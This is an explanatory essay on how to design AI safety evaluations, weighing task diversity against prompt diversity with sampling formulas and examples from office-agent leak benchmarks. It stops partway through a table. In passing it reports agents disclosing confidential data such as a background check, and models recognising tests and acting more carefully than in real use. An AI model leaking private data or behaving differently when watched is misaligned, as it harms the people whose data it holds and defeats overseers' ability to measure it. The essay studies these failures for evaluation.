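# Task diversity and prompt diversity in AI safety evaluations: which helps findings generalise

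## Task types, prompts and deployment conditions

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves in ways that could cause harm, such as giving dangerous advice or passing on private information. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts, collects the responses and counts how many are unsafe. The set never covers everything people will later ask the model to do, so the count is useful only to the extent that it generalises beyond the test. Evaluators can try to make it generalise better by adding new kinds of task (task diversity) or by varying the prompts within the kinds they already have (prompt diversity). Because testing costs money, they often have to choose between the two.

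Suppose an evaluator has tested an office agent, a language model that can read and write in a company's email, documents and calendar, for leaks of confidential data. The test covered ten kinds of office work. Each kind had ten scenarios, each scenario had two phrasings of the request, and the agent attempted each phrasing twice. Counting a complete attempt as one test call, that makes 400 calls. The evaluator can now afford 400 more. They would pay for ten new kinds of work on the same pattern. They would equally pay for ten more scenarios in each of the old kinds, or two more phrasings of every request, or two more attempts at every phrasing. Any of these gives a test of 800 calls, and a reader who saw only that total could not tell them apart. (The calls cost the same, but the preparation doesn't: a new kind of office work needs new files, new mailboxes and new rules about what is confidential.)

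The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance written for nine countries and the European Union, advises that diverse test items support broader inferences and that the number of items affects statistical power. It does not say what an evaluator with a limited budget should prioritise. It mostly covers tests of what models can do, and it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as leak tests.

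### Four levels of a test

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *AgentCIScope*. In one case, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate, using material in Gmail and Google Docs that includes a background check. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found the background check and disclosed it to the manager, although the update did not require it.

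The *task type* is the kind of activity, here reporting on a job candidate. Sharing a calendar with a client and updating a customer record would be other task types. Where to draw the line between types is partly a matter of judgement, and the choice can affect an evaluation's findings. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for agents in companies, sorts its 125 seed cases by the direction in which information travels through the organisation. Models leaked significantly more in messages going up the hierarchy than in those going down. An evaluator who treated "writing to a colleague" as a single task type would have averaged the results together and missed that difference.

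An *item* is one scenario within a task type. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, describe a scenario by the contents of the user's applications, the request, the recipient, the information the agent must share and the information it must withhold. Replacing the background check in the candidate's file with a medical note creates a new item. Changing only the recipient can also create one, because a message that suits the user's family may be inappropriate for a colleague.

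A *wording* is one way of phrasing or formatting an item without changing what it asks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) counts two prompts as variants of each other only if the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode all stay the same. "Send him an update on the candidate" and "Could you let him know where the candidate stands?" are variants by this rule. For *AgentCIScope*, Guo and colleagues turned 212 cases into 936 tasks by rewriting the instruction while keeping the files, people and protected details the same. Some of the rewritten instructions ask for a self-contained briefing, and others ask for a reusable template. Guo and colleagues regard the user's intent as unchanged, but a self-contained briefing is more than the original request asked for. By Messing's rule, these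 variants look more like new items built on a shared scenario than new wordings.

A *run* is one sampled response, or one complete interaction, on a fixed item and wording. Language models can respond differently to identical input, and in *AgentCIScope* each agent attempted every task five times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 leaked on 49.4% of the tasks in its first run and on 68.7% in at least one of the five runs. On about a fifth of the tasks, therefore, it leaked in a later run but not in the first. The higher figure counts a task even if only one of its five runs leaked, so it is not a better estimate of how often the agent leaks.

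| Level | What changes | Office agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | The kind of activity | Reporting on a job candidate; sharing a calendar |
| Item | The particular request or scenario | A candidate with a background check on file; a candidate with a medical note on file |
| Wording | The phrasing or format of the same request | "Send him an update"; "Could you let him know where things stand?" |
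| Run | Nothing: the model responds again | A second attempt with the same request and the same files |

### Two meanings of "prompt diversity"

People who write about evaluations use "prompt diversity" to mean both different items and different wordings of one item. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, recommends that prompts about hateful content cover different target groups, such as those defined by age, gender or religion, which requires different items. It also recommends varying the structure of prompts, and shows one hateful intent towards a minority written as an instruction, a question and a statement. This is close to rewording one item, though the model's task differs slightly between an instruction to list arguments and a bare statement.

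An evaluator learns different things from varying the tasks and varying the prompts. A hundred phrasings of the request about the candidate with the background check would show how phrasing affects that one leak, but nothing about leaks of salaries or travel bookings. In *AgentCIScope*, where the confidential details differ from case to case, agents on average leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. The surrounding scenarios differed as well, so the type of information may not account for the whole gap. Testing a hundred candidates with one phrasing would not show how phrasing affects leaks. If that phrasing happened to end with "include anything he might find useful", it could increase leaks in all hundred scenarios, and the evaluator would mistake an effect of the phrasing for a property of the agent.

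The claim that prompt diversity does little for generalisation might be true when the prompts are different wordings of the same item, but false when they are different items. Readers need to know which of these the researchers varied before they can draw conclusions from a comparison of "tasks" with "prompts".

### What the finding has to carry over to

Evaluators also mean different things when they say a finding generalises. The smallest step beyond the test is to *new wordings* of requests already in it. For example, the agent might still leak the background check when the recruiter rephrases the request. The next step is to *new items of a known task type*, such as other candidates with other files. The largest is to *new task types or new deployment conditions*, meaning the users, tasks, tools, instructions and interfaces involved in real use.

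Much of the statistical work on evaluations concerns new items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only one possible sample of those questions. Even this broader estimate covers only similar questions. It applies to more candidate updates of the kind in the test, but the calculation gives no basis for extending it to calendar tasks.

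Larger pools of items reduce the error in estimating performance on the benchmark's own kind of question. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, they do nothing to show whether that performance carries over to other task formats or to deployment. A model might score 95% on medical questions taken from textbooks and still do badly in a clinic, where questions arrive incomplete and mixed with details of a patient's circumstances. The chapter also counts new wordings, like deployment, among the changes that larger item pools don't address. In practice the two are worth separating, because an evaluator can write new wordings in an afternoon but can reproduce deployment only in part.

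Deployment conditions can change while the task stays the same. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's standing instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Guo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in two harnesses on the same 936 tasks. The model leaked on 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. Testing twice as many task types in only one harness would not have revealed this 11-point difference. Messing counts a change of harness as a change of prompt, which suits a statistical model of where measurement noise comes from. For generalisation, it belongs with deployment conditions, because a new harness changes both what the agent reads and what it can do.

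### Estimating a rate and looking for failures

Some evaluators want to estimate the *harm rate*, which is the share of runs, over a stated population of inputs, in which the unsafe behaviour occurs. For the office agent, the population might be every request that one company's recruiters will make next year. The mix of test inputs then has to match real use. If nine requests in ten concern interview times, those requests should dominate the estimate. Other evaluators want to find failures that nobody anticipated. Proportions matter much less to them, and a single leak from an unusual part of the system counts as a result.

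Both office tests were built to provoke failures. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a stand-in agent had already leaked information. Goel and Gurevych began with 28 handwritten seeds and altered them with a search algorithm that rewarded scenarios in which a stand-in agent completed the task and disclosed something it should have withheld. Of the 117 resulting scenarios, 75 depend on a vague request such as "summarise my list". That share reflects how often the search found such scenarios, not how often office workers write vaguely. Goel and Gurevych therefore use their leakage rates to rank agents, not to estimate leakage in deployment. The same caution applies to the single-run rates in *AgentCIScope*, which range from 32.5% to 94.4%.

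Even tests built to provoke failures usually target failures that someone has already named. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 of them as tests of predefined, known risks. Another 33 covered risks that researchers anticipate but do not yet understand well, and only two covered risks that nobody had foreseen. These counts depend on how the reviewers coded each benchmark, but recoding a few disputed cases would not change the imbalance. Most of the variety in these benchmarks is therefore among risks that were identified beforehand.

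The same review shows that a benchmark score can differ greatly from a harm rate. Yu and colleagues took the share of harmful prompts that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse, and multiplied it by how common such prompts are in a collection of real conversations. The model refused similar shares of the self-harm prompts (97.8%) and the hateful or toxic ones (95.1%), but after weighting, the estimated exposure was about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hateful or toxic content. The paper's figures for violence and sexual content are omitted here because they do not follow from its own formula. The calculation still assumes that people in real conversations ask in much the same way as the benchmark's prompts do, so the estimates depend on whether the benchmark results generalise.

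### Nested and crossed designs

How an evaluator combines tasks with prompts determines which effects they can separate. In a *crossed design*, the evaluator uses every prompt template with every task type. For example, an evaluation might have two task types, reporting on a candidate and sharing a calendar, and two instruction templates, one curt and one chatty. Suppose the agent leaks in 20% of runs on candidate reports with the curt template and 30% with the chatty one, and in 40% and 50% of runs on calendars (the numbers are invented). The chatty template adds ten percentage points for both task types, and calendars add twenty with either template.

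In a *nested design*, each task type has its own prompts. The candidate row holds two prompts written for candidate reports and the calendar row holds two others written for calendars, so a column no longer represents the same prompt across rows. The evaluator can still measure how much the prompts vary within each row, but can't tell whether a difference between rows comes from the tasks or from the style of their prompts. For example, with only one prompt per row, curt candidate reports at 20% and chatty calendars at 50% differ by thirty points, ten of which are due to the prompt style.

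Items are nearly always nested, because a candidate's background check, for example, cannot serve as an item in a test of calendar sharing. Wordings can be nested or crossed. Real designs often combine nesting and crossing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of automated essay marking, nested its writing prompts within two task types and crossed the raters with both. *AgentCIScope* nests instruction variants within cases and runs all twelve agents on every task.

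Crossing task types with prompts can reveal a *shared template effect*, which can arise when an evaluator uses one template for every task. If the template nudges the agent towards saying too much, it will raise the score on every task type. Adding task types does not average this effect away, and the evaluator can detect it only by adding another prompt. What counts as another prompt of the same kind is also open to dispute. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a plain prompt, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt in the style of document retrieval as samples from one family of prompting strategies. Messing would treat the switch to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor, since it may change what the test measures.

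The *judge*, the model or person who decides whether a response is unsafe, can also shift results across the whole grid. In *AgentCIScope* the judge is another language model, GPT-5.4, which receives the list of protected details and must identify the leaked value, where it went and at which step. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on sizing benchmarks with model judges, shows that if a judge is lenient towards one system in particular, only adding judges reduces the error, and adding items does not.

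*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also make findings generalise less well. If a simulated office contains only correspondence about one candidate and one background check, a model may notice that it is artificial and behave more carefully than it would in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. New task types set in the same simulated office would contain the same clues.

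## What sampling theory predicts

The evaluator of the office agent can use sampling theory to work out how best to allocate 400 more calls. This means assuming that the task types in the test are a random sample of all those the agent will handle in use. The assumption rarely holds exactly, but it gives a clear prediction to start from.

### The error in an estimated harm rate

Suppose the evaluator draws T task types at random, writes m prompts for each and runs every prompt once. A prompt here means one item in one wording, and the design is nested. A run scores 1 if the agent leaks and 0 if it does not. Every score is then the sum of four parts:

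score = overall harm rate + type effect + prompt effect + run effect

The type effect is the difference between the task type's leak rate and the overall rate. The prompt effect is the difference between the prompt's leak rate and its type's rate. The run effect is the difference between the observed result (0 or 1) and the prompt's leak rate. Each effect averages zero across all the task types, prompts or runs the evaluator could have drawn, and its variance (V_type, V_prompt or V_run) is called a variance component.

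The evaluator estimates the harm rate by averaging all T × m scores. Averaging n independent effects divides their variance by n. The suite contains only T type effects, because all the prompts within a type share one, but it contains T × m prompt effects and T × m run effects. The variances of independent effects add up, which gives:

variance of the estimate = V_type/T + (V_prompt + V_run)/(T × m)

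The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. The number of prompts per type, m, appears only in the last term. Adding prompts to the same ten types can therefore shrink that term almost to zero but leaves V_type/10 unchanged, whereas adding types shrinks both terms.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the two-level version, in which questions vary in difficulty and a model's answers to the same question vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources of variation data noise and prediction noise. Task types add a third level above the questions, and the same algebra applies.

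This example uses the made-up values V_type = 0.03, V_prompt = 0.01 and V_run = 0.04. When scores are 0 or 1, the three components must sum to p(1 − p), where p is the harm rate. This follows from the variance formula in *Beyond the Singular* (2025), a paper on sampling several answers to each benchmark question. Here the sum is 0.08, so the harm rate is about 8.8%. An agent would roughly fit these values if it leaked on 60% of runs in one task type out of ten and on 3% of runs in the other nine.

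With 400 calls, the evaluator could choose any of these designs:

| Task types | Prompts per type | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.056 | ± 11 percentage points |
| 100 | 4 | 0.021 | ± 4 percentage points |
| 400 | 1 | 0.014 | ± 3 percentage points |

With ten types, the margin of error is wider than the harm rate itself. For example, with the agent that has one leaky type in ten, a random sample of ten types includes no leaky type about 35% of the time. The evaluator then measures a harm rate of about 3% and calculates a small standard error, because the ten types have similar harm rates. Running forty prompts per type makes the evaluator more confident in this estimate, even though it is too low.

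The office test from the previous section had ten kinds of work, ten scenarios in each, two phrasings and two attempts. If V_prompt splits into 0.008 for scenarios and 0.002 for phrasings, the test's standard error is 0.056. Adding ten new kinds of work, which takes 400 more calls, reduces it to 0.040. Using those calls for more scenarios, phrasings or attempts instead leaves it at 0.056 to three decimal places.

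Even when the choice is only between more prompts and more runs, adding prompts reduces error more than repeating runs. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes the same number of calls as asking each one twice, but halves the variance. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, prove more generally that if only runs cost money, one run per prompt gives the smallest error.

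Miller advises against trying to eliminate V_run by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In a true-or-false version of the same example, the model at temperature zero always succeeds on half the questions and always fails on the other half, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so a leak test at temperature zero may measure a harm rate that no user will encounter.

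### A template shared by every task

So far every prompt has had its own wording. If all the tasks share one template instead, the template's effect adds to the error. Suppose this effect has a variance of 0.01, so that a typical template shifts the leak rate by about ten percentage points. A suite with K templates contains K of these shifts, so the variance of the estimate increases by 0.01/K no matter how many tasks the suite has. Messing's formula for evaluation error has a corresponding term, the variance between prompt variants divided by the number of variants, which doesn't depend on the number of items.

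| Design (400 calls) | Standard error with 1 template | Standard error with 40 templates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 types, 40 prompts each | 0.115 | 0.058 |
| 100 types, 4 prompts each | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| 400 types, 1 prompt each | 0.101 | 0.021 |

Testing 400 task types with one template gives a larger error (0.101) than testing ten task types with 40 templates (0.058). Rotating the 400 tasks through 40 templates, using each template for ten tasks, reduces the error to 0.021, still with 400 calls.

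Adding wordings therefore doesn't have to mean testing fewer tasks. Extra templates take time to write but require no extra runs. The evaluator should assign templates to tasks at random so that no template lands mainly on tasks prone to leaks. With one run per task, the evaluator can't tell whether a particular task leaked because of its template, but estimating the overall harm rate doesn't require knowing that. If templates turn out to make almost no difference, the evaluator has lost only the afternoon spent writing them.

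Confidence intervals that ignore a shared effect become less reliable as the test grows. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The usual 95% intervals, calculated from one judge and one prompt variant, performed reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the target value only 78% of the time. The extra matches had narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and prompt variant, which differed from the average over all judges and prompt variants.

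The same thing happens with a shared judge. On MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks scored by a language model, *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that two judges scoring 30 items can separate models with a reliability of 0.75 (where 1 is perfect), the same as one judge scoring 77 items. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items.

### When a new task type costs more than a new prompt

Counting only calls favours new task types too much, because they also take more preparation. Let c_type be the cost of setting up a task type and c_prompt the cost of writing and running one more prompt within it. A budget C then buys C/(c_type + m × c_prompt) task types. Substituting this for T in the variance formula and finding the m that gives the smallest variance leads to:

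m = √[(c_type/c_prompt) × (V_prompt + V_run)/V_type]

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe derive this formula for prompts and runs. It also applies to task types and prompts, because prompts are nested within task types just as runs are nested within prompts. With the components used above, the best number of prompts per task type is about four if a task type costs 10 times as much as a prompt, about 13 if it costs 100 times as much, and about 41 if it costs 1,000 times as much.

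In the formula, the best number of prompts per type depends on costs and variances but not on the total budget. Once each type has that many prompts, any remaining money should go to new types. An evaluator whose funding grows tenfold should therefore keep about 13 prompts per type and set up ten times as many types.

The evaluator doesn't need to hit the optimum exactly. Suppose the budget covers the cost of 10,000 prompts and the cost ratio is 100. With 13 prompts per type, the evaluator can afford 88 types, and the standard error is 0.020. With 5 prompts per type (95 types) or 40 (71 types), it is 0.021. The error grows noticeably only at the extremes, reaching 0.028 with 1 prompt per type and 0.025 with 100.

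A wrong guess about V_type matters more. If V_type, the variation in leak rates between task types, were ten times smaller, at 0.003, and the other components were unchanged, the best number of prompts per type at the same cost ratio would be 41 instead of 13. The case for task diversity over prompt diversity depends on how large V_type is in real safety tests, which researchers have to measure.

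### What similar prompts are worth

Evaluators often produce a large test by writing a few dozen prompts and generating variations on each. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an analysis of tests that try to provoke harmful output, uses a standard correction from survey statistics to show how much information such a test contains. The correction is called the design effect:

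design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same family. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would produce the same standard error. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give the same standard error as about 153 independent ones.

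Task types are also families, and in the worked example their ρ is V_type divided by the total variance, or 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. The 400 calls are equivalent to about 26 independent calls when they cover ten types and 188 when they cover a hundred. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that the effective sample size of one family levels off at 1/ρ as the family grows, which is about 2.7 here. Ten task types are therefore equivalent to at most about 27 independent prompts, however many prompts each type contains.

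The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. MGSM is more similar to a test with many rewordings, because a translation asks the same question in different words.

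Evaluators can avoid the mistake without estimating ρ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its data, drawing whole questions with all their paraphrases instead of individual paraphrases. Miller's formula for grouped questions also works directly from the scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this helps when some families contain near-duplicates and others don't, because a single value of ρ averages over the difference.

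Readers also need to know what the evaluator counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an older model. Of 328 test prompts, four produced a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not publish how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the harm rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

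### Task types that the sample misses

A standard error describes how an estimate would vary from one sample to another, but some evaluators mainly want to know whether the test includes a dangerous task type. Suppose the evaluator draws types in proportion to how often people use them, and one type makes up 2% of use. Each draw misses it with probability 0.98. The probability that every draw misses it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, for ten draws and about 0.13 for a hundred. Adding more prompts per type does not change these probabilities.

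Once a type is in the test, the number of prompts matters because a few prompts may not trigger an occasional leak. Suppose the agent leaks on 5% of runs in this 2% type. With 400 calls, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 16% for ten types with 40 prompts each, 31% for a hundred types with four prompts each, and 33% for 400 types with one prompt each. Most of the improvement comes from going from ten types to a hundred.

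Messing acknowledges that his statistical framework does not measure this kind of gap. A toxicity test can have a small standard error even if it leaves out coded hate speech, which it is supposed to cover.

### What a clean result shows

Kaur calculates how high a model's harm rate could still be when a test finds no harmful responses. If the prompts are independent, finding none in 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. Finding none in 2,100 prompts lowers the bound to 0.14%.

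These bounds are useful for common harms and nearly useless for rare ones:

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would fail about five times on average. A model with a rate of 0.01% would usually get a clean result, so the result does little to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. At rates this low, a single harmful response provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, by Kaur's measure.

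For very rare harms, even the largest feasible test gives little evidence of safety when it finds no harm. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible limit and asks only that a clean result double the odds that the harm rate is half of some feared level rather than the feared level itself. If the feared level is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result cannot double those odds, "whatever its prompt diversity". Diverse prompts are closer to independent, but Kaur's calculation already assumes independence.

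A clean result is weaker evidence when prompts come from the same family. Kaur recommends calculating the upper bound with a beta-binomial model, which allows the harm rate to differ between families. For 520 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, this model raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.2%. Putting the 153 independent prompts from the design effect into the original formula would have given 1.9%, but Kaur warns against this because the design effect is an approximation for variances and 153 is not a real count of trials.

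Improving an attack can provide more evidence than adding prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign in which the attacker adapts each attempt to the model's previous answer, succeeding 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign would then be as strong evidence of safety as a clean result on roughly 4,400 fixed prompts when the feared harm rate is 0.1%. These success rates are invented, and evaluators rarely know the real rates for their own attacks. The campaign also counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred attempts, since each attempt depends on the ones before it.

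### From the test to deployment

All these bounds apply to the population of inputs from which the evaluator drew the prompts. Kaur argues that they imply nothing about any other population. A model might cause harm only on one set of inputs, which could be almost absent from the test but make up nearly all the inputs in deployment. The model would then pass a test of almost any size and harm nearly everyone who used it. For the office agent, the harmful inputs might be email threads that include someone outside the company, if the evaluator's simulated mailboxes contain no such threads.

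To say anything about deployment, the evaluator has to assume something about how it differs from the test. One possible assumption is that no kind of input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The harm rate in deployment is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so an upper bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. (Kaur's own comparison of benchmark prompts with real user queries suggests that the two can differ a great deal.)

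That assumption fails if people use the agent for a task type that the test lacks, because any amount of real use is more than ten times zero. Adding the missing type solves this problem, which more prompts for the existing types can't do. This argument for task diversity doesn't depend on the size of V_type or on random sampling.

### How evaluators choose task types

The term V_type/T describes the error correctly only if the evaluator drew the task types at random from the ones that matter. Miller makes the equivalent assumption about questions, that they are random draws from an unseen infinite population. Real benchmarks often aren't random samples. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (not the testing framework with almost the same title) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. In 12.3% of cases, researchers took all their items from readily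 available datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some of them from such datasets.

Those figures are about items. Random sampling is probably even rarer for task types, because evaluators seldom have a complete list to draw from. They choose types they have thought of, can score automatically or already worry about.

Choosing task types by hand can work better than random sampling, because an evaluator who knows roughly how people use the agent can include something from every major area of use, whereas a random draw might skip one. It can also work worse if the chosen types are too similar. Ten task types set in one simulated mailbox probably resemble each other more than ten random types would, so an eleventh from the same mailbox will reduce the error by less than the formula predicts. In both cases, the standard error no longer measures the distance between the test result and the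 harm rate in deployment.

Researchers can avoid the assumption by making a narrower claim. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* treats its two types of writing task as fixed, because every future version of the exam would contain the same two, and treats the individual tasks and the raters as samples. When task types are fixed, V_type/T drops out of the formula. The standard error of the office test with ten types and 40 prompts each then falls from 0.056 to 0.011, but the result applies only to those ten kinds of work. A claim about office work in general still requires the larger standard error.

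The formula also uses the same V_prompt and V_run for every task type, though these can differ between types. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. In one, the models answered questions about small tables of data, and in the other they judged whether logical arguments were valid. They answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more between table questions. An evaluator who had no new questions to add would therefore learn more from repeated runs on the arguments than on the tables. The formula still gives the right overall error if V_prompt and V_run are averages across the task types and every type has the same number of prompts.

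### Measuring one model and ranking several

An *absolute estimate* gives the harm rate of one model. A *relative estimate* shows how models compare, for example which of two agents leaks less. If both agents attempt the same tasks, a task type that makes every agent leak raises both scores by the same amount, so its effect cancels out of the difference. *Knowledge without Wisdom* therefore defines absolute error to include every variance component, and relative error to include only those that involve whatever the researchers are comparing.

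Suppose two agents each have the variance components from the worked example above, and their leak rates across task types and prompts correlate at 0.9. With 400 calls per agent on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference between their leak rates is 0.028 with ten task types and 0.015 with 400. Going from ten task types to 400 nearly halves the standard error of the comparison, whereas it cuts the standard error of a single agent's leak rate by three quarters.

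Repeated runs are more valuable when the aim is to rank models, because chance variation in one model's responses doesn't cancel out chance variation in another's. Across many capability tests, Wang found that when models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If both models answer the same questions and their scores are averaged over many runs, a difference of two to four points is enough. The balance between the two kinds of variation could be different in safety tests, where most responses may be harmless.

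A shared template may also distort a ranking less. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, added an instruction to think step by step to a set of prompts, and separately repeated each prompt twice. Both changes shifted many models systematically. To the extent that a template shifts all models together, its effect cancels when an evaluator compares them. But Oyama and colleagues measured the probability that models assign to given answers, so their result may not extend to unsafe behaviour. If a template makes one agent leak and another more careful, the effect does not cancel, and adding tasks does not reduce it.

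Comparing two models can require more prompts than an absolute estimate for one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator who tests two models on separate samples needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. By contrast, 299 prompts are enough to make it unlikely that a model with a 1% harm rate will produce no harmful responses. Giving both models the same prompts would reduce the number needed for the comparison, but only to the extent that the models fail on the same prompts.

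Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release usually requires an absolute estimate, and having too few task types harms absolute estimates the most. The twelve agents in *AgentCIScope* all attempted the same 936 tasks, so their ranking could stay the same in another office even if all their leak rates changed.

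## Measured variation between tasks, wordings and runs

Whether adding task types is more useful than adding prompts depends on how much scores vary at each level. Formulas cannot supply those numbers, but several groups of researchers have measured some of them, mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Much of the apparent conflict between their results arises because the groups changed different things in the prompt and calculated percentages of different totals. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, one analysis attributes 2.7% of the variance to wording and another attributes more than half.

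### Questions and wordings on MMLU

Messing's method, total evaluation error, treats each stage of a test as a possible source of error. It fits one statistical model to all the scores, with variance components for each source and for interactions between pairs of sources. For example, a wording that makes one question harder without affecting the others adds to the interaction between questions and wordings.

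For MMLU, he gave three models 200 questions in four wordings, at three temperatures, and repeated every combination eight times. The variance of the average score breaks down like this:

| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Questions within a category | 72.2% |
| Questions that are harder for some models than for others | 10.5% |
| Categories | 7.7% |
| Models | 6.7% |
| Wording, alone and in interactions | 2.7% |

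Accuracy ranged from 83.9% in the worst of the four wordings to 85.3% in the best.

These percentages already reflect the size of the test, because Messing divides the component for questions by 200 and the one for wordings by 4. Questions still account for 72.2% after that much averaging, so the raw difference between the two components is far larger than the table shows. The raw wording component would be about 1,300 times smaller than the one for questions if the 2.7% came entirely from wordings that shift all questions together, and about 15% as large if it came entirely from wordings that affect particular questions.

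The shares would differ under another test design, even if the underlying effects were the same. If the total in the table is set to 100, using one wording instead of four raises wording's contribution from 2.7 to 10.8, about a tenth of the new total. If the evaluator also expands the test to 2,000 questions, the contribution of questions within categories falls from 72.2 to 7.2, but a wording that shifts every question in the same direction still contributes 10.8. Wording can therefore be a bigger source of error than the choice of questions in the larger test.

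Messing's simulation of different budgets shows the same turning point. He estimated the components in a pilot with 30 questions from a pool of 200. Guided by these estimates, his design used new questions first and added wordings only when the questions ran out. A test that asked each question once in a single wording stopped improving at that point, while the guided design eventually halved its error. At every budget, asking each question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design.

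Even if each of MMLU's 57 subjects counts as a category, the raw component for categories is at most about 3% of the one for questions. This does not show that an evaluator would gain little by adding task types instead of questions, because a model does the same thing in every subject, which is to read a question and choose a letter. The result shows that law and chemistry questions are alike in that respect, but it is weak evidence about moving from exam questions to managing someone's files. In safety tests, even categories within one activity can differ a great deal, as the leak rates for different kinds of information in *AgentCIScope* suggest.

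### Studies that find large wording effects

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts of eight popular benchmarks in ways that should not affect the right answer. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in performance for most of the open-weight models they tested. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the share was lower but still more than about 25%. Across all models, the share on MMLU was over half.

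Romanou and colleagues' percentage has a different meaning from Messing's. They record whether a model answers each question correctly in each version of the prompt, then split the variance of these results into differences between questions and changes within the same question from one version to another. They do not measure how much the average score changes between versions.

Wording can change many individual answers without changing the average score. In an invented example, a model takes a 200-question exam in many wordings. It always gets 120 questions right. It gets each of the other 80 right in half the wordings, and with any one wording it gets 40 of them right. Its score is therefore 160 out of 200, or 80%, with every wording. By the measure in *Brittlebench*, wording still accounts for 62.5% of the variance, because the result on each of those 80 questions depends on the wording.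 Any one wording is enough to measure the average score here, but not to tell whether the model fails on a particular question.

This explains part of the gap between the two MMLU results, but probably not all of it. Leaving aside noise between runs, Messing's figures imply that under Romanou and colleagues' method his wordings would account for at most about 15% of the variance, still far below half.

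Part of the remainder may be that noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once on each version of a question, so they count variation between runs as an effect of the prompt. They therefore describe the share they attribute to the prompt as an upper bound. Messing ran eight repetitions, which let him estimate the noise separately.

Following his rule for variants, Messing reworded only the instructions around the questions, while Romanou and colleagues altered the questions too. Romanou's team introduced typos, split and merged words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst version for each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

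| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
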